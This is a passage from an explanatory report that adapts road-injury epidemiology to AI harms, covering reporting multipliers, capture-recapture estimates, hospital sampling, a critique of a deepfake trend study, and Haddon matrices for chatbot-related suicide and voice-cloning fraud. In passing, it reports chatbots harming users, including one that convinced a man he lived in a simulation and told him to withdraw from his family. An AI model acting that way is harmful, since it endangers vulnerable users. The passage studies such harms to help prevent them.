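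NHTSA's multipliers look more precise than they are. They are based largely on a telephone survey from 2009 and 2010 that covered 2,299 crashes. Drivers had not told the police about 697 of them, or about 30% after weighting. In a similar survey in 1981, the figure was 47%. For vehicles damaged without injury to the people inside, the survey put the unreported share at 36%. But insurance companies' records contained many more claims than the survey implied, so NHTSA's analysts used those records instead and estimated about 60%. The rate for injuries includes an upward adjustment for injured passengers, whom the survey had covered only partly. Blincoe and colleagues applied these rates to crashes in 2019, nearly ten years after the survey.

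Ten years between surveys may be acceptable for road injuries, where reporting habits change slowly, but it would be far too long for AI harms. Suppose 10,000 people a year lose money to cloned voices, and 1,000 of them complain to the authorities. A survey that year would give a multiplier of 10. If publicity then leads 2,000 of the next year's 10,000 victims to complain, an analyst using the old multiplier would estimate 20,000 victims and wrongly report that the crime had doubled. A multiplier for AI fraud would need a new survey every year or so, with separate figures for small and large losses.

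### Counting the cases on neither list

Record linkage shows what one list misses from another, but some people appear on neither. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many. Zoologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks. In injury research, the two catches are two lists of casualties. With N₁ people on the first list, N₂ on the second and n on both, the Chapman formula estimates the total as:

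N = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) ÷ (n + 1) − 1

The following numbers are invented. In one year, a city's banks record 240 voice-cloning frauds and its police record 100, and 40 cases appear in both files. The banks therefore know about 40% of the police's cases. If they know about 40% of all cases, the total should be about 600, and the formula gives nearly the same answer:

N = (241 × 101) ÷ 41 − 1 ≈ 593

The two files contain 300 different cases, so about 293 would be in neither. The variance of the estimate is:

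(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)(N₁ − n)(N₂ − n) ÷ [(n + 1)²(n + 2)]

Here it comes to about 4,137, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 467 to 719.

*Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* (Sango, Testa and colleagues, 2016) used the same formula to estimate road casualties in Bamako, the capital of Mali. Over four months, health facilities recorded 3,587 casualties and police recorded 1,432. Software matched 400 people across the two lists, and the researchers matched another 203 by hand. The estimated total was 8,512, nearly twice the 4,416 people on the two lists combined. By this estimate, the police had recorded 17% of casualties and the health facilities 42%.

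The method assumes that both lists cover the same kind of case in the same place and period, and that every case has some chance of appearing on each. Researchers must also match records correctly, because false matches make the estimated total too low and missed matches make it too high. In Malawi, Samuel and colleagues estimated between 0.19 and 0.21 road deaths per 1,000 people a year. When they required ages to match, the estimate rose to between 0.45 and 0.59, because unidentified victims with no recorded age could no longer be matched.

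The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. This is rarely quite true. In Bamako, police involvement probably affected which hospital a victim went to. Researchers can partly allow for such links by dividing the cases into groups, estimating each group separately and adding up the results. Sango and colleagues' total ranged from about 8,000 to 10,300, depending on how they divided the cases. This range is much wider than the published 95% interval of 8,041 to 8,982, which accounts only for chance variation.

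NHTSA's telephone survey shows how large the error can be, because it also asked about crashes that drivers had reported to nobody. Of the vehicles damaged without injury to the people inside, drivers had reported 58.4% to both the police and an insurer, 5.8% only to the police, 20.4% only to an insurer and 15.3% to neither. An analyst who had only the police and insurance lists would estimate the last group like this:

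(5.8 × 20.4) ÷ 58.4 = 2.0%

The real share was more than seven times as large. Drivers who report a crash to their insurer are much more likely to report it to the police too, so the lists overlap more than independent lists would. This extra overlap makes the method underestimate how many cases are missing.

### Two databases, one supply of news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on journalists, so they are a poor pair for capture-recapture. Suppose AI systems harm 1,000 people in a year, each in a separate incident, and newspapers report 200 of the incidents. Each database picks up half of the reported ones at random, so each has 100 and they share 50:

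N = (101 × 101) ÷ 51 − 1 ≈ 199

The formula has accurately estimated the number of incidents in the news. The 95% interval would be narrow, at about 172 to 226, but the true total is five times as high. In practice the databases would probably overlap even more, since both are more likely to pick up a story that many outlets cover. One database may also pass its entries to another, as AIAAIC has done.

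Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If the OECD's software listed each of its 100 incidents twice, and only one copy of each shared incident matched the other database, the estimate would double to about 397. With errors in both directions, researchers could not treat the result even as a minimum.

Aviation researchers recently abandoned capture-recapture for a similar reason. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents from many countries, was originally going to include an estimate of the events missing from it and from two well-known global lists. The researchers dropped the plan because they had already imported both lists into the dataset, so the overlap showed only that the import had worked. They concluded that no statistical model of the dependence could correct this.

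Mengesha and colleagues use database counts more modestly, as a lower limit on the number of harms. That seems right, as long as the counts exclude duplicates, safety tests and composite reports.

A more promising pair for AI would be sources that don't rely on journalists, such as bank records and a victims' helpline for fraud, or hospital records and chatbot companies' logs for self-harm. These would still overlap too much, because severe cases are more likely to reach both, but analysts could estimate each level of severity separately. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should also publish the three input counts. In January 2026, *PLOS One* retracted a capture-recapture study of road deaths in Ethiopia whose estimates nobody could reproduce from the counts in its own tables (*Retraction*, 2026).

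### A sample of hospitals

The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) estimates national injury totals from a sample instead of correcting an incomplete national list. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission collects detailed records from a small number of hospitals and scales them up. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), which uses NEISS records to write safety tests for robots, describes a sample of about 100 hospitals with 24-hour emergency departments. These hospitals report about 500,000 injuries a year. Each record has diagnostic codes, details such as the patient's age, and a short description of what happened.

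The sample is stratified, which means that statisticians first sort hospitals into groups and then draw some from each. Every hospital in the sample stands for several others, and its weight is the number it stands for:

weight = hospitals in the group ÷ hospitals sampled from it

national estimate = sum of (cases × weight)

Suppose a country has 1,000 small hospitals and 600 large ones, and the sample includes 20 of the small ones and 30 of the large ones. Each small hospital in the sample has a weight of 50 (1,000 ÷ 20), and each large one has a weight of 20 (600 ÷ 30). If the sampled small hospitals treat a total of 8 injuries of some kind and the sampled large ones treat 45, the national estimate is (8 × 50) + (45 × 20) = 1,300. Real systems also adjust the weights when hospitals close or stop reporting.

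A system like this could produce national figures for self-harm after conversations with a chatbot, without relying on press coverage to find cases. But the estimate can only include what hospital staff write down. A nurse who treats an overdose will record the drug but probably won't ask about chatbots. Adding a standard question about them at the sampled hospitals would be far cheaper than adding it at every hospital. The sample might still contain few cases. With only nine, the standard error from chance alone would be about a third of the estimate, and a 95% interval would extend well over half the estimate in either direction.

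### Searching the notes

If there is no standard question about AI, researchers can search the written notes for mentions of it. *Counting the Uncounted* similarly used a model to search police officers' written accounts across a whole state for crashes that involved pregnant women or harm to a fetus. It confirmed 5,333 such crashes and estimated a total of 5,467 after allowing for classification errors.

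A search of psychiatric notes for harm involving chatbots could follow the same steps. Suppose a health service has a million notes, and a search for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and similar words picks out 400. Clinicians read these 400 and find that 120 describe harm, while the rest mention chatbots for other reasons, such as a patient using one to write a job application. The clinicians also read a random 10,000 of the remaining notes and find one more case, where the doctor wrote only that the patient "talks to the computer at night". One case in 10,000 implies about 100 among all the notes the search didn't pick out, so the estimate rises from 120 to about 220.

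The correction is very uncertain because it depends on a single note. The 95% range for missed cases runs from about 3 to nearly 560. For rare harms, a random sample of unflagged notes has to be very large to be useful, so widening the search terms and reading more of the results would probably be better.

Unlike news reports, health records give researchers a denominator, because they know how many patients the service treats. But the records cannot show how common the harm is among people who never see a doctor. Trends are also hard to interpret, because a psychiatrist who has just read about chatbots and delusions will start asking patients about them. A fairer comparison over time would use only patients whom staff had asked the same question.

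### Asking the public

A survey can reach victims who have told neither the authorities nor a doctor. Asking all victims whether they reported the harm provides the multiplier for estimating total cases from reported ones. To estimate how many people are exposed to voice-cloning fraud, Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data on age with survey data on who encounters scams. The same survey could count those who lost money, so the numerator and denominator would cover the same people.

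A survey would almost certainly find far more cases of sexual deepfakes than the databases do. If only one in 1,000 of the 249 million American adults who use the internet had been the subject of one, that would be 249,000 people. The AI Incident Database recorded 296 deepfake incidents of all kinds worldwide in eight and a half years. One incident can have many victims, but that is unlikely to account for the difference.

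Rare harms need large samples. Suppose 0.5% of people have been victims, and researchers want a 95% interval of plus or minus a fifth of that figure, or 0.4% to 0.6%. With p for the true share and r for the relative margin, the number of people they need is:

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × r²) ≈ 19,000

An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people would find about five victims, and chance could easily make it two or nine.

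Mistaken answers can distort an estimate even more than a small sample does. Suppose 20 of 10,000 people surveyed really have lost money to a cloned voice. If just 1% of the others say yes by mistake, perhaps because they lost money to an ordinary phone scam and assume that the voice was fake, that adds about 100 people. The survey would give a rate of 1.2%, six times the true rate. Asking when it happened, how much money was lost and why the person thinks the voice was cloned helps to catch these mistakes. Surveys can also undercount harms because respondents forget them, as NHTSA found when insurers had more claims than its survey implied.

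Surveys miss some victims. People who died by suicide cannot respond, a job applicant may not know that software rejected them, and the subject of a sexual deepfake may never find out that it exists. Surveys therefore suit fraud best. They would give only a minimum estimate for sexual deepfakes and are close to useless for biased decisions.

### Adjusting the deepfake count

When there is no second source of cases, analysts can try to correct the news-based count. Abraham and colleagues did this in 2026 with the 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They corrected for reporting delay, exposure and media attention, then looked for lasting changes in what was left.

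The correction for delay, often called nowcasting, uses the speed of past reports to estimate how many recent incidents are still to come:

corrected count = incidents reported so far ÷ share normally reported by this point

If a month has six incidents so far, and 60% of incidents are normally reported within that time, the corrected count is ten. Since 2021, 97.7% of deepfake incidents had reached the news within four months, so the researchers corrected only the last four months. They multiplied the latest month's count by at most five. The correction leaves out the delay before editors enter an article in the database, so counts for recent months may still be too low.

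For media attention, they used the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They put everything into one regression, with t for time:

ln(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches + ln(exposure)

A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents. The 95% interval implied by the published standard error runs from 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many, so the data are compatible with no effect (p = 0.121). It is also unclear whether searches lead to incidents or incidents lead to searches. When faked images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, people searched for "deepfake" because of a real incident. In such cases, adjusting for searches would remove part of the harm the researchers wanted to measure.

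The database can itself create media attention. In 2026 one of its blog posts called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Such coverage may lead readers to notice and submit more cases.

### What GitHub stars measure

To measure exposure, Abraham and colleagues estimated how much usable deepfake software was in circulation. They used stars on GitHub, which users give to software projects they like or want to find again. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects and halved each star's weight every 24 months, so 1,000 stars from two years ago count as 500 today.

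GitHub stars mostly measure interest among programmers. Someone can star a project without running it, or make a fake nude on a commercial website without using GitHub. The projects the researchers name are for swapping faces, so growth in voice cloning may not show up at all. The researchers also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so measured exposure could grow at most tenfold over the period, even if the real number of deepfakes grew a thousandfold.

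After these adjustments, the researchers found a lasting upward shift in March 2022, about a year before the surge in the raw count. They concluded that deepfake harm had moved from a "dormant" to an "endemic" phase and stayed there for 43 months. They linked the shift to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both seem to have appeared only in 2023, after the shift.

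The date is less certain than it sounds. The algorithm divides the series into periods with different averages, and the analyst sets a penalty that controls how many periods it finds. The main result has three periods. When the researchers tried other half-lives for the stars, the main break came in February 2022. A rerun with the original 24 months put it in September 2021. With a lower penalty, the algorithm found five periods:

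| Period | Incidents per month | Adjusted signal (standard deviations from average) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 – September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February – September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

In this version, the big change came in January 2023, when the raw count also jumped. The signal for 2025 was almost back to its level before 2020, even though there were 66 times as many incidents per month. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had really become less harmful per use or the number of stars had grown faster than the number of incidents.

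The signal is also a poor measure of how dangerous deepfakes were. It is the gap between the observed and expected number of incidents on a logarithmic scale, and the expected number includes a curve for time (the terms with t and t²) that would absorb a smooth increase in danger. The signal therefore shows only when incidents departed from their trend. The study is good evidence that reported deepfake incidents rose sharply and stayed high, which is also clear from the raw counts, but it is weak evidence about harm per deepfake.

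### Did any policy reduce deepfake harm?

Abraham and colleagues also looked at 22 laws, company policies and other events, and compared the adjusted signal in the three months before each with the three months after. The signal fell by 1.78 standard deviations after a TikTok policy from August 2020 (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests), and rose by almost exactly as much after Facebook's competition to build deepfake detectors in December 2019. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety from November 2023, had a significant effect. They concluded that rules for platforms can work, while broad international measures cannot reach anonymous users.

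The data cannot support that conclusion. In 2020 the database had about one deepfake incident every four months, so a three-month window typically contained one or none. If incidents happened at random at that rate, 47% of these windows would be empty. The apparent effects of TikTok's policy and Facebook's competition could easily come from one or two incidents happening to fall on one side of a date. Over the longer run, the raw count was slightly higher after TikTok's policy than before.

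The test for the AI Act has a different flaw. The researchers measured its effect from August 2024, when the Act entered into force, but most of its obligations did not apply until later. Finding no effect by November 2024 is therefore weak evidence about whether the law works.

TikTok's policy applied to one platform, while the database covers the whole world, so even a very successful policy might not have noticeably changed the total. A better test would be to sample TikTok videos at random before and after the change, count the deepfakes and how many people watched them, and do the same on a platform that had not changed its rules.

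## Where to intervene: before, during and after the event

Even with a complete count of harms, people have to work out what to change. A mayor who knows exactly how many people died on the city's roads last year still has to choose between breath tests, guardrails and ambulances. Injury researchers set out such choices in a table called the Haddon matrix.

### Three phases of a crash

When William Haddon ran the federal road-safety agency in the late 1960s, most safety work still aimed to prevent crashes. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, Haddon called this far too narrow. He traced his view to Hugh De Haven, a First World War pilot who had survived a serious crash and wondered why others died in much gentler ones. In 1942 De Haven published a study of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. Later experiments supported his conclusion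 that the human body can survive most crashes if something holds it in place and cushions it.

Haddon divided the problem into three phases. The pre-crash phase covers whatever makes a crash more likely, such as drunk drivers, burst tyres and badly designed roads. The crash phase covers whatever determines how badly the crash injures people. The post-crash phase covers what happens to the survivors, including how soon an ambulance arrives and whether its crew knows first aid, which many American crews in the 1960s were not required to know.

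Haddon estimated that at least one car in five would at some point be in a crash in which someone was hurt by hitting its interior. He used the whole life of a car as the denominator to answer people who objected that crashes were too rare to justify designing cars around them.

The matrix crosses these phases with the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. Later versions split the surroundings into physical and social. The version below, for a car crash, combines examples from Haddon's work with some from a matrix on SafetyLit, an online index of injury research.

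| | Person | Vehicle | Physical surroundings | Social surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Sober, attentive drivers | Good brakes and tyres | Barriers between pedestrians and traffic | Laws against drink-driving |
| During the crash | Wearing a seat belt | Airbags, and steering columns that absorb energy | Sign posts that give way when a car hits them | Police enforcement of belt laws |
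| After the crash | Good general health | Fuel tanks that don't leak and catch fire | Ambulances close by | Public money for trauma care |

A measure belongs in the phase in which it takes effect. An airbag may be installed ten years before a crash, but it belongs in the "during" phase because that is when it works.

*Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) gave the phases the more general names pre-event, event and post-event, and applied them to burns, poisonings and even polio. Before there was a polio vaccine, parents kept children away from swimming pools to avoid exposure to the virus, which was a pre-event measure. Vaccination works in the event phase because it prevents paralysis in a child who is exposed. Treatment and rehabilitation belong to the post-event phase.

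### Protection that needs no cooperation

Baker and Haddon also distinguished active measures, which work only if each person does something, from passive ones, which protect people without any action on their part. Telling people to boil their water is active, and purifying the public supply is passive. They preferred passive measures where feasible, largely because of the American experience with seat belts.

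Efforts to persuade people to wear seat belts had had little success. In a town with two cable networks, researchers tested a professionally made television campaign by showing it on only one of them. Its viewers saw the messages many times but were no more likely to wear belts than viewers of the other network. Buzzers and warning lights in 1972 cars made no substantial difference either, because most people found ways around them. In 1974 carmakers fitted a lock that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. In early results, about half of drivers in these cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock. Drivers hated the lock, and Congress banned the requirement that year.

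These results matter because the benefit of a measure depends on how many people it protects as well as on how well it works:

share of deaths prevented = share of people protected × reduction in risk among them

Haddon cited Swedish research in which lap and shoulder belts cut deaths by as much as 80%. If a quarter of people wear them, belts prevent at most 20% of deaths (0.25 × 0.80). If half do, the figure is 40%. An airbag that cut the risk by only 40% would do just as well, provided every car had one. (This assumes that people who don't wear belts are no more likely to crash than people who do, which is probably generous to belts.)

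According to Scanlon and colleagues, NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 people in the United States between 1975 and 2017, more than die on American roads in a typical year. The airbags did not prevent the crashes, and the people they saved did not have to do anything. The figure comes from a model, since nobody can identify the individuals who would otherwise have died, but even an error of a third would leave a very large benefit.

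Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that airbags going off had also killed 320 people by January 2009. Early airbags were dangerous for people who sat in the wrong position, and engineers later changed the designs. AI safeguards could easily cause harm too. A chatbot that ends every conversation in which someone mentions suicide may protect some users and leave others alone when they most need help. A surveillance system therefore has to record both whether the chatbot had a safeguard and what the safeguard did.

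### Ten strategies

In 1973 Haddon published a list of ten strategies for reducing injuries. They follow from the idea that energy does the damage, and they run roughly in the order of events. Jensen, Patton and colleagues (2005), in *Materials-Handling Hazard Controls*, applied a 1980 version to factories and mines. In plain words, with examples partly from their work and partly from Baker and Haddon, the strategies are:

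1. Don't create the hazard (don't make gunpowder).
2. Create less of it (build slower cars).
3. Prevent its release (put a safety catch on a gun).
4. Slow the release or spread it out (make cloth that burns slowly).
5. Separate people from it in time or space (use traffic lights).
6. Put a barrier in between (wear a hard hat).
7. Change its harmful qualities (round off sharp edges).
8. Make people more resistant (treat osteoporosis).
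9. Respond quickly to damage that has begun (send a mine rescue team).
10. Repair and rehabilitate.

Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, point out that most of these strategies change the surroundings and require no action by the person at risk. They particularly value the first strategy because it makes people consider whether a dangerous product, such as an all-terrain vehicle, has to exist at all. An app whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs seems an equally good candidate for this strategy.

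The list applies to AI better than the theory behind it does. Engineers can measure how much force a ribcage withstands and design a steering column to stay below it, but nobody can measure how much encouragement a suicidal person withstands. A cloned voice also harms its victim without any transfer of energy. Baker and Haddon had already extended the theory to drowning and poisoning, where they thought similar principles applied. For AI, the strategies and the matrix are best used as checklists for finding possible measures, since they can't be used to predict how well a measure will work.

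### A suicidal user and a chatbot

Nobody seems to have published a Haddon matrix for AI harms, so the two that follow are only illustrations. The closest equivalent is probably a guide to public chatbots from MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The guide divides an exchange into phases and lists ways to prevent harm in each.

The first step is to decide what the event is. Baker and Haddon define the event phase as the interaction between the person and whatever does the damage, which here means the conversation about suicide. A suicide attempt that follows the conversation therefore belongs to the post-event phase, as does anything that makes the attempt less likely to be fatal.

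| | User | Chatbot | Physical surroundings | Social surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Write a plan for bad nights, with names to call | Test each new model on long conversations about suicide | Keep a teenager's phone out of the bedroom at night | Train doctors and school counsellors to ask about chatbot use |
| During the conversation | Contact someone named in the plan | Withhold information about methods, and stop any role-play about dying | Keep a helpline button on the screen | Have trained counsellors ready to join the chat |
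| After the conversation | See a doctor within days | Carry the warning over into the user's next chat | Lock away medicines and guns | Alert a relative whom the user chose in advance |

The intervention with the best evidence is changing the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's October 2025 update reduced bad replies about self-harm in real conversations by an estimated 65%. This was a passive measure, because it reached every user of the updated model without their having to do anything. But the company measured only replies, and nobody knows how many suicides or injuries the change prevented.

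There is also good evidence that making a common method of suicide harder to reach saves lives. Many people in Britain used to kill themselves with the poisonous coal gas in their kitchens. As the country switched to natural gas in the 1960s and 1970s, the total number of suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third, so most of the people who would have used gas cannot have turned to another method. The change illustrates Haddon's argument, since it prevented deaths without doing anything about people's despair. It also suggests that some of the most useful measures against chatbot-related suicide may not involve chatbots.

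The helpline button costs little, but it is probably weaker than it looks because it is an active measure aimed at people who may be least able to act. A company should at least count how many people pressed the button and reached a counsellor, since how often it appeared would be a poor measure of success.

### A call in a cloned voice

In the second illustration, a criminal copies a woman's voice from a video and rings her father, pretending she has been arrested and needs bail money. The event begins when he answers the phone and ends when the money leaves his account.

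| | Target | Cloned voice | Phone and payment systems | Social surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Agree on a family password | Require the speaker's recorded consent before copying a voice | Block calls that display a false number | Make voice-cloning companies check who their customers are |
| During the call | Hang up and ring back on a known number | Add a hidden mark to synthetic speech, so that phones can warn the listener | Hold large first payments to a new account for a day | Train bank staff to question sudden requests for bail money |
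| After the money leaves | Tell the bank immediately | Use the hidden mark to trace the customer who made the voice | Freeze the money at the receiving bank | Require banks to refund victims |

Criminals can avoid the measures aimed at the voice by choosing software without them. Consent checks and hidden marks would still stop careless criminals and make voice cloning less convenient for the rest. The measures for the target depend on a frightened parent remembering a rule during an emergency. The television experiment with seat belts gives little reason to expect much from a publicity campaign about passwords.

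The payment system looks more promising. A one-day hold gives the father time to reach his daughter, and it can work even if he suspects nothing. There is also some evidence for freezing money. In 2024 the FBI froze about two-thirds of the money in the fraudulent transfers that its recovery team pursued, although victims had reported these cases quickly and few involved cloned voices. There is little evidence about the effect of interventions in most other cells.

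Both tables have only one column for the AI system itself. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives some support for that balance. It used cases from the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms by which AI causes harm. According to the summary from CSET, which published the report, no single approach to prevention fits all six, and measures that deal only with the model can miss failures of human oversight and problems with how an organisation fits AI into its work. Many of the harmful systems were built for a single purpose, and the risk of harm was only weakly related to how capable the model was.

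### Turning cells into fields

The matrix also helps in designing a report form, because analysts can evaluate a measure only if someone recorded whether it was in place. FARS covers all three phases, from the driver's blood alcohol to the times an ambulance was called and arrived. An equivalent form for chatbots would need to record the user's age and the model version from before the conversation, the safeguards triggered during it, and how long it took for a person to help.

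Several research groups have proposed or used parts of such a form. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sorted 1,901 AI incidents by whether the harm arose from the provider's intended use or misuse, and by whether it began in the system's own behaviour, in people's use of the system, or in wider systems such as the labour market. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds contextual factors, such as the tools an AI agent could use, and the agent's cognitive errors. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a scheme for security incidents, has fields for the stage of the system's life and whether other systems might have the same problem.

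For the post-event phase, *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) reviewed 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC and recorded how people and organisations responded. Some paid compensation, recalled a product or audited an algorithm, but many cases ended with a general statement or a vague promise to investigate.

| Field | Phase | Closest thing in current AI records |
|---|---|---|
| User's age | Before | Usually only in the text of a news story |
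| Model version | Before | Often missing, since the AI Incident Database doesn't require the exact model |
| Intended use or misuse | Before | Coded in *Whose Risks Count?* |
| Tools the system could use | During | Proposed in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* |
| Safeguard triggered, and after how many messages | During | No standard field |
| Time from first warning to human help | After | No standard field |
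| What the company did next | After | Tagged responses in the AI Incident Database, and the actions coded in *What Comes After Harm?* |

The gaps mostly concern what happened during the event, the phase where Haddon's approach has had its greatest successes. The editors can hardly be blamed for this, because a journalist can find out a victim's age, but only the company can say which model replied and whether a safeguard was triggered.

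*Whose Risks Count?* also tells coders to record only the first place where the harm arose. The categories then add up to 100%, but the record omits later chances to prevent the harm. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply, a lonely user comes to rely on it, and nobody answers the helpline, there are three places to intervene, and a good form would have a field for each.

Even if every field were complete, the data would need careful interpretation. Comparing people who died in crashes with people who survived makes seat belts look protective, which fits with other research on belts. The same comparison could mislead for chatbots. Suppose a safeguard had gone off in 70% of conversations before a suicide and in 5% of other conversations about low mood. The safeguard would seem to cause suicides, but the far more likely explanation is that it goes off when someone is in danger, just as ambulances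 are more likely to attend fatal crashes than minor ones. To find out whether the safeguard helps, an analyst would have to compare people in similar danger, or the company could compare two versions of it in a randomized trial.

### Harms with no clear event

A car crash takes less than a second, but many AI harms build up over months. *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users* includes overdependency, damage to real relationships and effects on critical thinking, none of which has a moment that separates "before" from "after".

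Sometimes an analyst can choose which moment to count as the event. In a house fire, it could be when the cigarette falls, when the sofa catches light or when the smoke overcomes a child. The choice is arbitrary, like the 30-day limit for road deaths, but it does little harm if everyone makes the same one. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a man with no history of mental illness whom a chatbot convinced that he was living in a simulated reality. He followed its instructions to have "minimal interactions" with friends and family. The event could be the day he first cut someone off, because his belief began to do visible damage then and friends might remember the date.

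This won't work for a gradual loss of critical thinking. The ten strategies may still help, because they apply to long exposures as well as sudden events. A school could reduce the amount of the hazard by limiting chatbot use to certain lessons, or separate pupils from it in time by having them write a first draft alone. *A life course approach to injury prevention* places the matrix within a longer view of how risks develop over a person's life, which seems to suit this sort of harm better. But the rows of the matrix add little for slow harms, and repeated measurements of the same people would be more useful than a form about an event.

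### Attackers who adapt

Measures against crimes that use AI can become less effective as criminals find ways around them. A guardrail on a road, by contrast, works as well in its tenth year as in its first, because drivers aren't trying to get past it. If phones begin to detect synthetic speech, fraudsters will test synthetic voices against the detector until one gets through. A measure's effect in its first month may therefore be a poor guide to its effect a year later.

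Researchers have already used the matrix for deliberate attacks. Yan and Yu (2019), in *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies*, asked nine experts to fill one in for bombings on underground railways, and the experts listed the terrorists' determination and abilities among the human factors. Yan and Yu's data also show how quickly such a table can go out of date. A matrix from 2003 might well have left out suicide attacks, which first appear in the data in 2004. Only nine of the 111 bombings between 1970 and 2017 were suicide attacks, but they caused 54% of the deaths.

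Adding a column for the attacker, dating each entry and revising the table every few months are all reasonable responses, but it is better to prefer measures that work whatever the attacker's method. Baker and Haddon made this argument for airbags, which protect people whether the crash happened because the driver was drunk, the driver was inexperienced or a tyre burst. A hold on large payments likewise works against a cloned voice, a human impressionist or a forged email. Criminals can still switch to gift cards or cash. If a hold prevents £10 million of losses but criminals make £4 million of it back by other routes, the real benefit is £6 million. Analysts can measure this only by counting all fraud, whatever the technology.

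### Causes inside organisations

The most serious objection comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of people, machines and institutions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that describing an accident as a chain of events leaves out the conditions that made it possible, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. Dobbe (2025) holds in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, its management and the law, and never of an AI model alone.

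The space shuttle Challenger is their standard example. A rubber seal failed in the cold in 1986, and a matrix would have a cell for a better seal. But some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk, and the organisation had come to treat warning signs as normal. Kroll and colleagues also describe Boeing's 737 MAX. Under business pressure, Boeing persuaded regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. It behaved differently in the MAX, but nobody told the pilots, and people died in a series of crashes.

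The AI example is even harder to fit into a matrix because nothing broke and there was no event. American hospitals chose patients for extra care with a model that used their past care costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs for the same illnesses, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but missed this.

Layers of protection can fail for the same reason. MITRE's guide compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses 20% of dangerous conversations. If they fail independently, 8 of 1,000 dangerous conversations get past all three (0.2³ × 1,000). But if the company trained all three on the same examples, none of which contained role-play, their failures will coincide. If role-play makes up 100 of the 1,000 conversations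 and defeats every safeguard, about 101 get through, although each safeguard still misses only 20% overall. Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model for treating failures as random when they depend on how the system is built.

Haddon's approach is closer to system safety than it may seem. Baker and Haddon complained that people blamed crashes on the driver when a change to the system could have prevented them. The social column of the Haddon matrix can also hold organisational measures, and Yan and Yu label theirs "social environment/organizational culture". Making banks refund fraud victims is one such measure, since it gives banks a reason to improve the measures in all the other cells. Some injury researchers want to go further. *From monocausality to systems thinking*, on sports injuries, proposes systems thinking as a complement or alternative to the older causal models.

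Baker and Haddon's second reply is that the most important cause need not be the best place to intervene. Psychological and cultural factors contribute to many crashes, but screening drivers' personalities would probably save fewer people than guardrails. This is a good argument for airbags, but it works less well for AI companies. The same organisation develops the model, builds the safeguards and decides whether to delay a release, so a company that rushes one of these will probably rush the others.

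The objection therefore applies mainly to using the matrix to explain why harms happen, and much less to using it to find interventions to try. A report form could include a few organisational fields, such as whether staff had raised the problem before and who approved the release, but a coder will rarely know the answers. Investigators with access to the company could find them for a small number of serious cases. System safety also has gaps. *Risk of What* argues that the discipline still needs to expand to cover psychological harm, the main harm in the chatbot case.

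### Choosing from the list

The matrix doesn't show which measures to choose, and it can list more factors than any government can act on. Derakhshani, Sadeghi-Bazarghani and colleagues (2019) collected 467 factors in road injuries from 57 articles for *Extending classic Haddon’s matrix for road safety promotion*. Merging duplicates left 76 factors, 41 of them in the pre-event phase.

Filling in a matrix does not lead people to passive measures either. In *Social Determinants of Health and Injury Among Children*, Goodon, Gawaziuk and colleagues (2025) compared linked records of 9,853 children in hospital with injuries and 49,442 other children in Manitoba, Canada, then used a matrix to propose twelve measures for the groups at higher risk. They classified ten of the twelve as active, mostly education of some kind, and the other two as a mixture of active and passive. The data were far better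 than anything available for AI, but the proposals relied heavily on the approach that Haddon had distrusted 50 years earlier.

Later versions of the matrix add a third dimension, criteria for judging each option, commonly effectiveness, cost, fairness, people's freedom and public acceptance. *Preventing overdoses involving stimulants*, a plan for research on drug deaths, uses cost, feasibility, acceptability, equity and timeline. *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* suggests choosing the most feasible or influential action within each of the twelve cells. This could mean funding a weak measure because it is the best in its cell, while passing over the second-best measure in a cell with much stronger options.

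Baker and Haddon were blunter about money. They rejected the saying that a measure is worth it "if it saves just one life", because the same money might save several lives elsewhere. The formula for seat belts gives a way to compare two measures against voice-cloning fraud. The numbers here are invented:

| | Family passwords | One-day hold on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Victims a year without the measure | 10,000 | 10,000 |
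| Share the measure reaches | 10% | 60% |
| Frauds stopped among those it reaches | 80% | 40% |
| Frauds prevented | 800 | 2,400 |
| Cost | £2 million | £12 million |
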